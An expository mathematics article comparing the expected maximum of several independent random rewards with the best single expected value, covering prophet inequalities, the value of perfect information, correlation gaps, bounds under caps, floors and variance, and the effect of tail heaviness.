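# The expected maximum of independent random rewards compared with the best single expected value

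## Which two quantities are compared, and why?

The expected maximum of several random rewards is the average size of the largest one. The best single expected value is the largest of their separate averages. On average, someone who sees every reward before choosing gets the expected maximum, while someone who must choose before seeing any of them can do no better than the best single expected value. Probability theorists study the gap between the two to learn how much foresight is worth, and decision analysts use it to value information.

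The set-up has n options, of which the decision-maker may take one. Option i pays a reward X_i, a random number that is never negative. The decision-maker knows each reward's distribution, meaning the values it can take and their probabilities, but not the value that will come up. The rewards are independent: learning one of them gives no clue about the others. The expected value E[X_i] is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. Three definitions follow:

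- The best single expected value is mu = max E[X_i]. Take the average of each option first, then pick the largest average.
- The expected maximum is E[max X_i]. Pick the largest reward in each possible outcome first, then average over outcomes.
- The ratio R is E[max X_i] divided by mu.

Suppose one option pays 1 for certain and the other pays 10 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. Both have mean 1, so mu is 1. The larger of the two rewards is 10 with probability 10% and 1 with probability 90%. The expected maximum is therefore 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and R = 1.9. The extra 0.9 comes entirely from the cases where the gamble fails and someone who can see this takes the sure 1 instead.

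The second option in this example is a long shot, which Hill and Kertz (1981), in *Ratio Comparisons of Supremum and Stop Rule Expectations*, used to mean a reward that is very large with a tiny probability and otherwise zero. They had in mind a probability below one in a million, but added that any small constant would do. Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2025), in the draft textbook *Prophet Inequalities*, give the same example with a general probability ε of winning 1/ε. The expected maximum is then 2 − ε, so R approaches 2 as the prize becomes rarer and larger. R is lower when the rewards are less extreme. For example, if two options each give a reward of 1 or 2 with equal probability, the best mean is 1.5 and the expected maximum is 1.75, so R is about 1.17.

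### Three people facing the same options

The advance chooser commits to one option before seeing any reward, and so can expect at most mu. Choosing at random does not help, because a weighted average of the expected values never exceeds the largest of them. The prophet knows all the rewards beforehand and takes the largest. The gambler is between the two, seeing the rewards one at a time and having to accept or permanently reject each before seeing the next.

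The gambler's expected reward depends on the order of the options. If the sure 1 comes first, the gambler expects 1 whether they take it or wait for the long shot, which is no better than the advance chooser. If the long shot comes first, the gambler takes the 10 if it appears and the sure 1 otherwise, for an expected reward of 1.9, the same as the prophet's. In general, the gambler can expect at least mu, by ignoring the other rewards and waiting for the option with the best mean, and at most the expected maximum, because nobody can take more than the largest reward.

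*Semiamarts and finite values* (Krengel and Sucheston, 1977) began the comparison of prophet and gambler. According to Hill and Kertz, the paper showed that the best general limit on the prophet's expected reward is between two and four times the gambler's. D. J. H. Garling then proved that the limit is two times, and the proof appeared in Krengel and Sucheston's longer 1978 article.

Hill and Kertz also write R for a ratio, but they divide the prophet's expected reward by the gambler's, not by the advance chooser's. When the sure 1 comes first, both ratios equal 1.9. When the long shot comes first, the prophet-to-gambler ratio drops to 1, while E[max X_i]/mu stays at 1.9 because the order doesn't affect the expected reward of the prophet or the advance chooser.

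R is never below 1 because, in every outcome, the largest reward is at least as large as the reward of any option fixed in advance. Its average is therefore at least as large as that option's average. Applying this to the option with the best mean gives E[max X_i] ≥ mu, even if the rewards are not independent. Equality holds only when one option is certain to be at least as good as all the others, such as a sure 5 beside a reward that never exceeds 5, in which case foresight has no value because it would never change the choice.

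### The price of perfect information

In decision analysis, the difference E[max X_i] − max E[X_i] is called the expected value of perfect information. It is the most that a person who cares only about average reward would pay to learn all the rewards before choosing. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano (2024), in *The value of perfect information for the problem*, trace the idea to the statisticians Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, who defined it as a price in 1961. Ronald Howard named it "clairvoyance" in 1966, and Klemens Szaniawski worked out the case of finitely many options and outcomes in 1967.

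The running example is an old textbook problem about a company that owns land with a one-in-four chance of holding oil. Drilling brings a profit of $700,000 if there is oil and a loss of $100,000 if there is none. Another firm offers $90,000 for the land. Drilling has an expected value of $100,000, so the company drills if it must decide now. If it knew whether there was oil, it would drill when there was and sell when there wasn't, for an average of 0.25 × 700,000 + 0.75 × 90,000 = $242,500. Perfect information is therefore worth the difference, $142,500.

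The same figure is the expected regret of drilling. If there is oil, drilling was the best choice and the regret is zero. If the land is dry, the company has lost $100,000 when it could have sold the land for $90,000, so its regret is $190,000. The land is dry with probability 0.75, which makes the expected regret 0.75 × $190,000 = $142,500. In general, an option's expected regret is the expected maximum minus that option's mean. The option with the highest mean therefore has the lowest expected regret, and that lowest regret is the value of perfect information.

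Boncompte Pons (2018), in *The expected value of perfect information in unrepeatable decision-making*, thinks a manager is unlikely to pay $142,500 for a report when drilling costs only $100,000 and settles the question beyond doubt. But drilling is not equivalent to buying the report, because a company that drills a dry hole also loses its buyer. A company that pays $120,000 for the report still averages $122,500, more than it would by drilling without it.

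Her other, stronger complaint is that expected values describe an average over many repetitions, but the company decides only once. If it pays the $120,000, it will lose $30,000 in three cases out of four. She proposes a lower cap on the fee, here $90,000, which also takes account of the loss the manager wants to avoid and the best payoff available in the bad case. This is an objection to judging one-off choices by averages at all, so it applies to the best single expected value as much as to the expected maximum. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a recent article in decision analysis, shows that the increase in expected utility and the highest price worth paying always rank sources of information the same way across different decisions only if utility is linear in the reward, meaning that the decision-maker is neutral to risk. R belongs to this linear case, in which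 the two measures coincide.

### Why divide instead of subtract?

The expected value of perfect information equals mu × (R − 1), so R expresses the same gain as a ratio. For the oil company, R is 242,500/100,000 = 2.425.

The ratio R has no units. If we count the company's money in thousands, the difference falls from 142,500 to 142.5, but R does not change. R can therefore be compared across problems of different sizes, and a single theorem can cover all of them. A general bound on the difference has to depend on the scale of the rewards. For example, Hill (1981) showed that when rewards lie between a and b, the prophet's advantage over the gambler is at most (b − a)/4, which is proportional to the range.

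However, R alone doesn't show whether seeing the rewards before choosing is worth the cost. R is 1.9 for a choice between a sure cent and a 10% chance of ten cents, and also for a choice between a sure million dollars and a 10% chance of ten million. Seeing the rewards first is worth 0.9 cents on average in the first case and $900,000 in the second. Someone deciding whether to commission a $1,000 study needs to know the difference between the two expected values.

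R also depends on where zero is. Suppose the oil company has $100,000 in the bank and counts it as part of the outcome. Drilling now leaves it with $800,000 or nothing, and selling leaves it with $190,000. The best mean rises to $200,000 and the expected maximum to $342,500. The difference is still $142,500 and no decision changes, but R falls from 2.425 to about 1.71. A large enough balance would bring R arbitrarily close to 1. So the ratio makes sense only where zero has a natural meaning, such as no money received or no lives saved. Economic utility has no such zero, because adding a constant to every utility changes no preferences.

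Negative rewards cause worse problems. Hill and Kertz compare a sure reward of 1 with a fair coin toss for plus or minus 2M. The toss has mean zero, so the best mean is 1. The expected maximum is half of 2M plus half of 1, or M + 1/2, so R can be arbitrarily large with only two options. Most of this comes from the small denominator. If M = 10, lowering the sure reward from 1 to 0.01 only reduces the expected maximum from 10.5 to 10.005, but it raises R from 10.5 to 1,000.5. At a sure reward of zero, R is undefined. If every option has a negative mean, then for a given best mean, a higher expected maximum lowers R. For example, a sure loss of 1 and an even chance of losing 0 or 2 have a best mean of −1 and an expected maximum of −0.5, so R is 0.5 even though foresight is useful. With nonnegative rewards, none of these problems can occur, except that R is undefined if every reward is always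 zero.

### Two things a "reward" can be

The formulas do not settle what X_i stands for, and there are two quite different readings.

X_i can be a payoff drawn once, such as a bid for a house or a prize in a sealed box. The textbook by Correa and colleagues uses this model, in which accepting a value ends the game. X_i can also be a fixed quality that the decision-maker does not yet know, such as how good a restaurant is. The randomness then reflects the decision-maker's uncertainty, and they can return to a good option after finding it.

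The readings give the same number for a single choice but different numbers over many choices. Suppose a familiar restaurant is worth 1 per visit, and a new one has a 10% chance of being worth 10 per visit and is otherwise worth nothing. Over 100 visits, a diner who picks one restaurant in advance and sticks to it can expect a total of 100, while a diner who knew the quality of both from the start would average 190. If a diner instead tries the new place once and that meal reveals its quality, the first visit is worth 1 on average and the remaining 99 average 1.9 each. The expected total is 189.1, so one trial provides nearly all of the gain from knowing both qualities in advance.

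Suppose the new restaurant is replaced by a slot machine that pays 10 with probability 10% on each pull, independently of earlier pulls. The means and the single-round R are the same as before, but trying the machine reveals nothing about the next pull. Someone who must decide before each pull can expect 100 from 100 rounds, however experienced they are, and only someone who foresaw every pull could expect 190. A large R therefore favors experimenting only to the extent that what one learns still holds in later rounds. Most real cases lie between these two. A restaurant, for example, has good and bad evenings, so one meal is rough evidence of its quality.

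### Light and heavy tails

Two rewards can have the same mean but differ greatly in how often they are enormous. That depends on how fast the probability of exceeding x falls as x grows in the tail, the part of the distribution far above the average.

Suppose two rewards both have mean 1. The first is exponential and exceeds x with probability e^(−x). The second follows a power law with a minimum of 1/2 and exceeds any x above that with probability 1/(4x²). The chance of a reward above 10 is about 1 in 22,000 for the exponential and 1 in 400 for the power law. For a reward above 20, the chances are about 1 in 485 million and 1 in 1,600. Doubling the threshold from 10 to 20 makes exceeding it about 22,000 times less likely for the exponential reward but only four times less likely for the power-law reward, and that factor of four is the same for any starting threshold of at least 1/2.

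A heavy-tailed reward is one whose chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. In the main case it falls like x^(−alpha), where alpha is called the tail index and equals 2 in this example. A smaller alpha means a heavier tail, and the mean is infinite when alpha is 1 or below. Among rewards that exceed 10, the average is 11 for the exponential reward and 20 for the power-law reward.

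A single long shot, for all its drama, is not heavy-tailed in this sense, because it never pays more than 1/p.

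## How large can the ratio get with n options?

With n options whose rewards are never negative, R is at most n. The proof is short. The largest of several nonnegative numbers is one of the terms in their sum, so it cannot exceed the sum:

max X_i ≤ X_1 + X_2 + … + X_n.

Taking expected values of both sides gives E[max X_i] ≤ E[X_1] + … + E[X_n]. Each of the n means is at most mu, so the right-hand side is at most n × mu, and dividing by mu gives R ≤ n. This bound doesn't require independence, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the rewards are dependent.

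Stopping one step earlier gives a sharper bound: R is at most the sum of the means divided by the largest mean. This bound equals n only when all the means are equal. If one option has mean 1 and nine others have mean 0.05 each, R is at most 1.45, however much the nine rewards vary. If each option's mean is half the previous one's, R stays below 2 for any number of options. Having many options therefore makes foresight very valuable only if many of their means are close to the largest. By the same reasoning, removing option i lowers the expected maximum by at most E[X_i]. Someone about to investigate ten options can drop one with a tiny mean and lose little on average, even if its reward is occasionally huge.

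The sum of the rewards exceeds their maximum by the total of the rewards the prophet leaves behind. For R to come close to n, the means must be nearly equal and the prophet must rarely leave anything behind. Both conditions hold when each option has the same very small chance of the same large reward and otherwise gives nothing, because two options then rarely give a reward at once.

### Independent long shots

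Take n independent long shots, each paying 1/p with probability p, so that mu is 1. The largest reward is 1/p if at least one long shot pays, and zero if they all fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

R = (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p.

| Number of options | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 1.999 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 9.56 | 9.96 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 63.40 | 95.21 |

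As p shrinks, R approaches n in every row, so no constant smaller than n can replace n in the bound. In the first column, R levels off near 10 because no reward there is larger than 10, so the expected maximum can't be larger than 10.

For small p, R is about n − n(n − 1)p/2. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of options, and both options in a pair yield the prize with probability p². When that happens, only one of the two prizes of 1/p counts, which lowers R by p per pair on average. For R to be within 1% of n, the prize has to be about 50(n − 1) times the mean, or 450 times for ten options and nearly 5,000 times for a hundred. Rewards must therefore become more extreme as n grows for R to stay close to n. For any fixed distribution with a finite mean, R grows more slowly than n.

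These large ratios come from rare events. With ten options and p = 0.001, all ten fail 99% of the time, and both the prophet and the advance chooser get nothing. In the other 1% of cases, the prophet gets 1,000, but the advance chooser has picked a winning option only about one time in ten.

Replacing one of the long shots with a sure reward of 1 does not change R. If another long shot succeeds, the maximum is the same with either option. If all the others fail, either option adds 1 on average. That is why the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a 10% chance of 10 had R = 1.9, the same as two long shots with p = 0.1.

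With two or more independent options, the ratio R can approach n but never reach it. R equals n only if all the means equal mu and the maximum always equals the sum, so that no two rewards are ever positive at once. But a reward with a positive mean has a positive probability of being above zero. If two such rewards are independent, the probability that both are above zero is the product of their individual probabilities, which is also positive. The maximum is therefore sometimes less than the sum, and the expected maximum is less than the sum of the means.

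### How dependence changes R

If the rewards are not independent, R can equal n exactly, even with modest prizes. Suppose someone draws one of ten numbered tickets at random, and option i pays 10 if ticket i comes up and nothing otherwise. Each option has a 10% chance of paying 10, so its mean is 1. One option pays on every draw, so the expected maximum is 10 and R = 10.

At the other extreme, all ten options may pay on the same ticket. Each still has a 10% chance of paying 10, but they win and lose together, so choosing among them gains nothing and R = 1. With independent draws, R is 6.51. Each option has the same distribution in all three cases, so the ratio depends heavily on how the rewards are related, which studying the options one by one would not reveal.

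Positive dependence often comes from a shared condition. Suppose ten ventures all rely on a technology that has a 20% chance of working. If it works, each venture succeeds with probability 50%, independently of the others. Each venture has a 10% chance of success overall, as before. But the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 20%, so with prizes of 10, R drops from 6.51 to about 2.

*Optimal transport and risk measurement for order statistics* (Lin, Sun and Wang, 2026) proves that the expected maximum is smallest when all rewards rise and fall together. R is then 1 if the options are identical, but can be higher if they differ. The sure 1 and the 10% chance of 10 have R = 1.9 under any dependence, because a constant can't be correlated with anything.

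### The correlation gap

The expected maximum under independence can't be far below its value under the most favorable dependence. In *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009) studied planners who know the probability of each event but not how the events are related, and so treat them as independent. They defined the correlation gap as the largest expected value possible under any dependence, divided by the expected value under independence. The journal version, *Price of Correlations in Stochastic Optimization*, calls this ratio the price of correlations.

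Their theorem covers functions of a set that are monotone, meaning that adding an item never lowers the value, and submodular, meaning that an item adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. The largest prize in a set is such a function, since a new prize is less likely to beat many others than a few. For all these functions the gap is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. The expected maximum of independent options is therefore at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest expected maximum possible with the same individual distributions.

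For the maximum, there is a short proof that works for any distributions:

1. Pick a level t and let s be the sum, over all options, of the probability that the reward exceeds t.
2. Under any dependence, the chance that at least one reward exceeds t is at most s, and also at most 1.
3. Under independence, that chance is at least 1 − e^(−s), because an option with probability q of exceeding t fails to do so with probability 1 − q ≤ e^(−q).
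4. Dividing 1 − e^(−s) by the smaller of s and 1 gives a share that is lowest at s = 1, where it is 1 − 1/e.
5. The mean of a nonnegative reward is the area under the curve of its chance of exceeding t, so the same share applies to the expected maximum.

The guarantee is a little better when the number of options is fixed. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2026), in *Counterexample to a conjecture on the pairwise independent correlation gap using AI*, give the known bound of 1/(1 − (1 − 1/n)^n) on the gap. The expected maximum of independent rewards is therefore at least 75% of the best possible under correlation with two options, 70% with three and 65% with ten. The ticket example meets this limit, since 6.51 is 65.1% of 10, and Agrawal and colleagues use the same construction to show that their bound is tight. Equal prizes are the worst case for a family of functions that includes the largest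 prize, according to *On the Correlation Gap of Matroids* (2022).

Independence lowers the ratio most, compared with mutually exclusive prizes, when one option pays on average. When prizes are much rarer, two of them seldom coincide, so making them mutually exclusive adds little. With ten independent options that each pay with probability p = 0.01, the ratio is 9.56 out of a possible 10.

Yan (2010), in *Mechanism Design via Correlation Gap*, used the theorem to compare auctions with posted prices. Suppose an optimal auction among ten similar buyers always sells the item, so each buyer wins with probability 10%. The seller could instead post a price that each buyer would accept with probability 10%. The auction always has exactly one winner, but buyers offered a posted price decide independently, so sometimes none accepts and the item sells only 65% of the time. By Yan's argument, the seller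 still earns at least 65% of the auction's revenue. The guaranteed share is higher with more items, because proportionally less is lost when too many buyers accept at once. For ten items and any number of buyers, it is about 87%.

The guarantee limits only how much someone can underestimate the expected maximum by wrongly assuming independence. The true value is at most 1.58 times their estimate, but they can overestimate it by a much larger factor. For ten long shots with p = 0.001, assuming independence gives 9.96, but the true value is 1 if they all win or lose together. In practice, overestimating seems more likely, because options in the same field tend to share conditions for success, as the ten ventures did.

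Even when every pair of options is independent, R can still differ from its value under full independence. For example, three options could each pay 2 depending on the tosses of two fair coins: the first pays if the first coin shows heads, the second if the second coin shows heads, and the third if the coins match. Any two of these options are independent, but at least one of the three always pays, so R = 2. If the third option instead pays when the coins differ, the pairs are still independent, but none of the options pays when both coins show tails, so R = 1.5. With three fully independent options, R would be 1.75.

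Ramachandra and Natarajan proved earlier that, when all prizes are equal, the best pairwise independent arrangement reaches at least three quarters of the largest expected maximum. They conjectured the same for all monotone submodular functions, but in 2026 they used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro to find a counterexample with five items. Ramachandra (2026), in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence*, then proved the conjecture for four items, also with AI assistance. For monotone submodular functions in general, the guaranteed share falls to 1 − 1/e as the number of items grows, which is no better than under full independence.

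### Maximally dependent rewards

The statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out which dependence makes the expected maximum as large as possible, and called such variables maximally dependent. Their starting point is a refinement of the bound by the sum. For any level d, the largest reward is at most d plus the amounts by which the rewards exceed d:

E[max X_i] ≤ d + E[(X_1 − d)^+] + … + E[(X_n − d)^+],

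where (x)^+ means x if x is positive and otherwise zero. Setting d = 0 gives back the sum of the means. Bertsimas, Natarajan and Teo (2004), in *Tight Bounds On Expected Order Statistics*, credit Lai and Robbins, along with Ross, with the result that the best choice of d makes this bound exact: some dependence attains it.

For continuous rewards, the best d is the level at which the n probabilities of exceeding it add up to 1. These probabilities can be pictured as slices that exactly fill a wheel, with slice i representing the probability that X_i exceeds d. The rewards can then be arranged so that option i exceeds d exactly when the pointer lands on slice i, without changing any option's own distribution. Exactly one reward is above d on every spin, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. Lin and colleagues show that such an arrangement exists for any set of distributions. It also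 gives the maximum the highest possible chance of exceeding every level at once, so anyone who prefers larger rewards would find it at least as good as any other arrangement, whatever their attitude to risk.

If the n options are identically distributed, the largest possible expected maximum, however their rewards are correlated, is the average reward in the best 1/n of an option's outcomes. Correa and colleagues derive the same quantity as an upper limit on the prophet's reward from identically distributed independent options. For ten exponential rewards with mean 1, the best tenth of outcomes begins at about 2.30 and averages about 3.30. If the ten rewards are independent, their expected maximum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93. This is 89% of the largest possible value, well above the guaranteed 65%.

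Bertsimas and colleagues also bound R when only means and variances are known. If all n options have the same mean and a standard deviation of c times that mean, then R is at most 1 + c√(n − 1), however the options depend on one another. For independent options, older results by Gumbel and by Hartley and David lower this limit to 1 + c(n − 1)/√(2n − 1). With ten options and c = 1, as for exponential rewards, the two limits are 4 and 3.06. R can equal n only if c is at least √(n − 1), which is 3 for ten options, and the prizes in the ticket example have exactly that value of c.

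## How does a limit on the size of rewards change the worst case?

Ten independent options bring R within 1% of 10 only if each prize is about 450 times the mean. Many rewards can't be that extreme: an exam has a top mark, and a bidder for a house has only so much money. Suppose no reward can exceed a cap B, and let k = B/mu be the cap as a multiple of the best single expected value. For n independent options with rewards between 0 and B,

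R ≤ k(1 − (1 − 1/k)^n).

The right-hand side is the value of R when each of the n rewards equals the cap with probability 1/k and is zero otherwise. For example, if no reward can be more than ten times the best mean, R is at most 6.51 for ten options.

### Why only zero and the cap matter

The proof changes the options one at a time, without ever lowering the expected maximum:

1. Pick option i, hold the other rewards fixed, and let m be the largest of them. As the reward x of option i rises from 0 to B, the maximum stays at m until x reaches m and then equals x. This graph is convex, so it never rises above the straight line joining its two ends, which have heights m and B.
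2. Replace X_i with a reward that equals B with probability E[X_i]/B and otherwise 0. The mean stays the same. The average maximum is now the height of the straight line at E[X_i], which is at least as high as the average before.
3. Because the rewards are independent, the same replacement works for every value of m. The expected maximum therefore doesn't fall. Do this for each option in turn.
4. Now every option pays B or nothing, so the expected maximum is B times the chance that at least one pays: B(1 − (1 − E[X_1]/B) × … × (1 − E[X_n]/B)).
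5. No option pays with probability above mu/B = 1/k. Raising every probability to 1/k can only make it likelier that at least one pays, so the expected maximum is at most B(1 − (1 − 1/k)^n). Dividing by mu gives the bound.

Suppose two independent options each pay 1 or 2 with equal probability, and rewards are capped at 2. Their best mean is 1.5 and their expected maximum is 1.75. Replacing the first with an option that pays 2 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise raises the expected maximum to 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.875. Replacing the second in the same way leaves it at 1.875. R therefore rises from about 1.17 to 1.25, the bound for n = 2 and k = 4/3.

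Options that each give a reward of B with probability 1/k and otherwise nothing reach the bound exactly, so no smaller bound can hold. The example shows that they are not the only worst case, because replacing one of these options with another that has the same mean does not change R, as with the long shots earlier.

When the means differ, the formula in step 4 gives a tighter limit than the final bound. For one option with mean 1 and nine with mean 0.05, the sum of the means limits R to 1.45. Capping rewards at 10 lowers this limit to 1.40.

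Step 3 fails if the rewards depend on one another, because the mean of X_i may then change with m. The ten numbered tickets have k = 10 and R = 10, well above 6.51. If any dependence is allowed, the limit on R is the smaller of n and k. Mutually exclusive prizes reach this limit when n is at most k. When n is larger, the prizes can overlap so that at least one option always yields a prize, which also reaches the limit.

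This proof uses older results. Hoeffding (1955), in *The Extrema of the Expected Value of a Function*, showed that, under general conditions, to find the extreme expected value of a function of independent variables with given ranges and means, one need only consider variables that take at most two values. Convexity implies that these two values are the ends of the range. Researchers in stochastic programming, which optimizes plans with uncertain inputs, call the replacement in step 2 the Edmundson-Madansky inequality. Madansky (1959), in *Bounds on the Expectation of a Convex Function*, gave the version for several variables, and *Solving SLP Recourse Problems with Arbitrary Multivariate Distributions* notes that it is valid only for independent variables.

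These researchers wanted such bounds partly because, as *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* explains, the exact value of perfect information is often too much work to calculate. In *Sharp Bounds on the Value of Perfect Information*, Huang, Vertinsky and Ziemba (1977) applied the inequality to planning problems with a penalty for each shortage or surplus. In *Optimal moment inequalities for order statistics from nonnegative random variables*, Papadatos (2018) used the same all-or-nothing rewards to show that the sum of the means is the best general bound on the expected maximum. He let the prize grow without limit, and stopping at a prize of B instead gives the formula in step 4.

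### The scarcer of options and range

R can't exceed k, because no reward exceeds B, and it can't exceed n either. The worst case always comes within 37% of the lower of these two limits:

(1 − 1/e) min(n, k) ≤ k(1 − (1 − 1/k)^n) ≤ min(n, k).

The left-hand inequality holds because (1 − 1/k)^n is at most e^(−n/k), so the worst case is at least k(1 − e^(−n/k)). As a share of min(n, k), this bound is lowest when n = k, where it equals 1 − 1/e. Agrawal and colleagues found the same factor for the correlation gap. Here it compares independent prizes with the best possible arrangement of prizes of the same size.

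| Number of options n | Cap as a multiple of the best mean, k | Largest R | Share of min(n, k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9.56 | 95.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 6.51 | 65.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.9997 | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 100 | 63.4 | 63.4% |

The limit on R depends mainly on the smaller of n and k. With a cap of ten times the best mean, going from a hundred options to a million raises the limit by about 0.0003. With ten options, raising the cap from 100 to a million times the best mean raises the limit by less than 0.45.

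When n and k are equal, increasing either one raises the limit. Starting from n = k = 10, doubling the number of options raises the limit from 6.51 to 8.78, while doubling the cap raises it to 8.03. Adding options also closes the remaining gap to the ceiling faster than raising the cap does. With k = 10, 29 options are enough to reach 95% of the ceiling of 10, whereas with n = 10, the cap must be about 88 times the mean to reach the same level. This is because the chance that every option fails shrinks exponentially as options are added, but the loss from two options succeeding together shrinks only in proportion to 1/k.

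### Adding a floor

A cap on rewards limits R only in combination with the best mean. If we know that rewards lie between 0 and 10 but know nothing about their means, there could be ten options that each have a one-in-a-million chance of paying 10 and otherwise pay nothing. Then k is a million and R is almost 10.

A positive lower limit changes this. Measure rewards in units of the smallest possible reward, so that they lie between 1 and H. The proof works as before, with 1 in place of 0, and the worst options pay H with probability p and otherwise 1. Their mean is 1 + (H − 1)p, so

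R = (1 + (H − 1)(1 − (1 − p)^n)) / (1 + (H − 1)p).

If the best mean is known, it determines p. If only H is known, the limit on R is the largest value of this formula over all p. The prophet gains little when p is very small, because all the options usually pay 1, or when p is large, because the advance chooser already does well. For n = H = 10, the worst p is about 0.107, which gives a best mean of 1.96 and an expected maximum of 7.10, so R is about 3.62.

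| Number of options n | Largest reward over smallest, H | Worst p | Largest R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.11 | 3.62 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.04 | 6.89 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 8.83 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.026 | 7.58 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005 | 9.52 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.011 | 32.2 |

If H grows while n stays fixed, the limit tends to n. This is because when p shrinks like 1/√H, the mean grows like √H, which makes the floor negligible, while two options succeed together less and less often. If n grows while H stays fixed, the limit tends to H, because p can be small enough to keep the mean near 1 even though at least one of the many options almost always gives H.

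When n and H are equal and large, let p = x/n. Then R/n is close to (1 − e^(−x))/(1 + x), which is largest at x ≈ 1.15. There R is about 0.32n, about half of the 0.63n that long shots reach when n = k and there is no floor. The floor makes this difference because the worst case without it relies on options whose reward is usually zero.

With two options, the maximum of R is 2√H/(1 + √H), reached at p = 1/(1 + √H). Even when H = 100, so that the largest reward is 100 times the smallest, R is at most 1.82, still some way below 2. In many everyday choices H is far smaller. If a job seeker expects ten independent salary offers and the highest possible salary is twice the lowest, R is at most 1.58, and it would stay below 2 with any number of offers.

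### The largest difference

A cap and a floor also limit the difference E[max X_i] − mu, the expected value of perfect information. Take rewards between 0 and 1. For a given best mean p, the options that maximize R also maximize the difference, which is then

1 − (1 − p)^n − p.

This difference is largest when n(1 − p)^(n−1) = 1, or p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)), where it equals n^(−1/(n−1)) × (1 − 1/n).

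| Number of options | Best mean | Expected maximum | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.385 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.945 |

If rewards lie between a and b instead of between 0 and 1, the difference is b − a times as large. The rewards can be negative, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the difference unchanged. The oil company's possible results run from a loss of $100,000 to a profit of $700,000, a range of $800,000. With two options, perfect information is therefore worth at most a quarter of that, or $200,000. The best mean, $100,000, is a quarter of the way up the range, which lowers the limit to $150,000. The actual value was $142,500. It would have been exactly $150,000 if the other firm had offered $100,000 for the land instead of $90,000.

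The ratio R and the difference are largest at very different success probabilities. Ten options that each pay 1 with probability 0.001 have an R of 9.96 but a difference of only 0.009. Raising the probability to 0.226 lowers R to about 4.1 and raises the difference to 0.70.

An advance chooser's worst loss approaches the whole range as options are added, while the gambler's never exceeds a quarter of it.

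### Limiting the spread

All-or-nothing rewards are as spread out as a given range and mean allow. Limiting their spread lowers R further. One measure of spread is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a reward from its mean. *More bounds on the expectation of a convex function* (Ben-Tal and Hochman, 1972) uses it to sharpen Madansky's bound for independent variables. *MAD dispersion measure makes extremal queue analysis simple* (van Eekelen, den Hertog and van Leeuwaarden, 2019) gives a new proof and uses the result to find the longest possible average waits in queues.

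Suppose each reward lies between 0 and B, with mean mu and deviation d. In the worst case, the reward equals 0 with probability d/(2 mu), B with probability d/(2(B − mu)), and mu the rest of the time. The proof replaces the straight line in step 1 with a line that bends at mu and touches the convex graph at 0, mu and B.

For ten options with mean 1 and a cap of 10, all-or-nothing rewards have a mean absolute deviation of 1.8 and give R = 6.51. R is at most 4.61 if the deviation is 0.9, and at most 1.86 if it is 0.18. Cutting the deviation to a tenth therefore removes most of the prophet's advantage, even though a reward of ten times the mean remains possible.

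Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the more familiar measure, but it makes this problem much harder. Van Eekelen and colleagues explain that when variance is fixed, the worst distribution for one option depends on the rewards of the others, so the options can no longer be replaced one at a time.

The gap can also be bounded when the rewards have no cap and only their total variance V is known. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that independent errors with mean zero and total variance V have an expected maximum of at most √((n − 1)/(2n)) × √V. Each option's reward is its mean plus such an error, and no mean exceeds mu, so E[max X_i] − mu has the same upper bound. If the rewards can depend on each other in any way, the bound is √2 times as large.

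For ten independent options with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, V is 10 and R is at most 3.12. Gumbel, and also Hartley and David, found a slightly lower limit of 3.06 because they assumed that the options are identically distributed.

The worst case for a given total variance is a set of options with different prizes and odds. In the construction by Viakhirev and colleagues, scaled so that every mean is 1, option j pays j with probability 1/j and otherwise nothing, for each j from 1 to n. The first option is a sure 1, the second a 50% chance of 2, and the last a 1/n chance of n. The last option contributes 1 on average, and when it pays nothing, the maximum is the best of the others. Repeating this argument for the remaining options gives an expected maximum of (n + 1)/2. Ten options therefore have R = 5.5 with a total variance of 45. Ten identical options that each have a 1/10 chance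 of paying 10 have a higher R of 6.51, but their total variance is 90.

With ordinary rewards, the difference can be well below this limit, especially when there are many options. For rewards drawn from the same normal distribution (a bell curve), the difference is 73% of the limit with ten options and 45% with fifty.

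## How does the heaviness of the tail set the ratio?

A cap on rewards limits R for any number of options, and a known variance limits it to a multiple of the square root of n. Many rewards have neither a known cap nor a known variance. The return on a start-up has no known maximum, and a power law with alpha of 2 or below has infinite variance. In such cases, the tail of the distribution determines how fast R grows with n. To isolate the tail's effect, let all n options be independent and have the same distribution, with mean mu. R then depends only on n and the shape of that distribution.

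### What one more option adds

Suppose someone adds an nth option to n − 1 others. By symmetry, the newcomer is the best of the n with probability 1/n. If it is, it raises the maximum by the gap between the best and the second-best reward. If it isn't, the maximum stays where it was. Therefore

E[max of n] − E[max of n − 1] = (1/n) × (average gap between the best and second-best of n).

For exponential rewards, the average gap is always mu, because a reward that exceeds some level does so by mu on average, no matter how high the level is. The nth option therefore adds mu/n to the expected maximum, and R is the harmonic number H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about ln n + 0.577. With 100 options, R is 5.19.

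For rewards spread uniformly between zero and an upper limit, the expected maximum approaches that limit as the number of options n grows, and R = 2n/(n + 1), which is always below 2. R also cannot exceed 2 for any nonnegative reward that is symmetric about its mean mu, because such a reward could exceed 2 mu only if it could also fall below zero.

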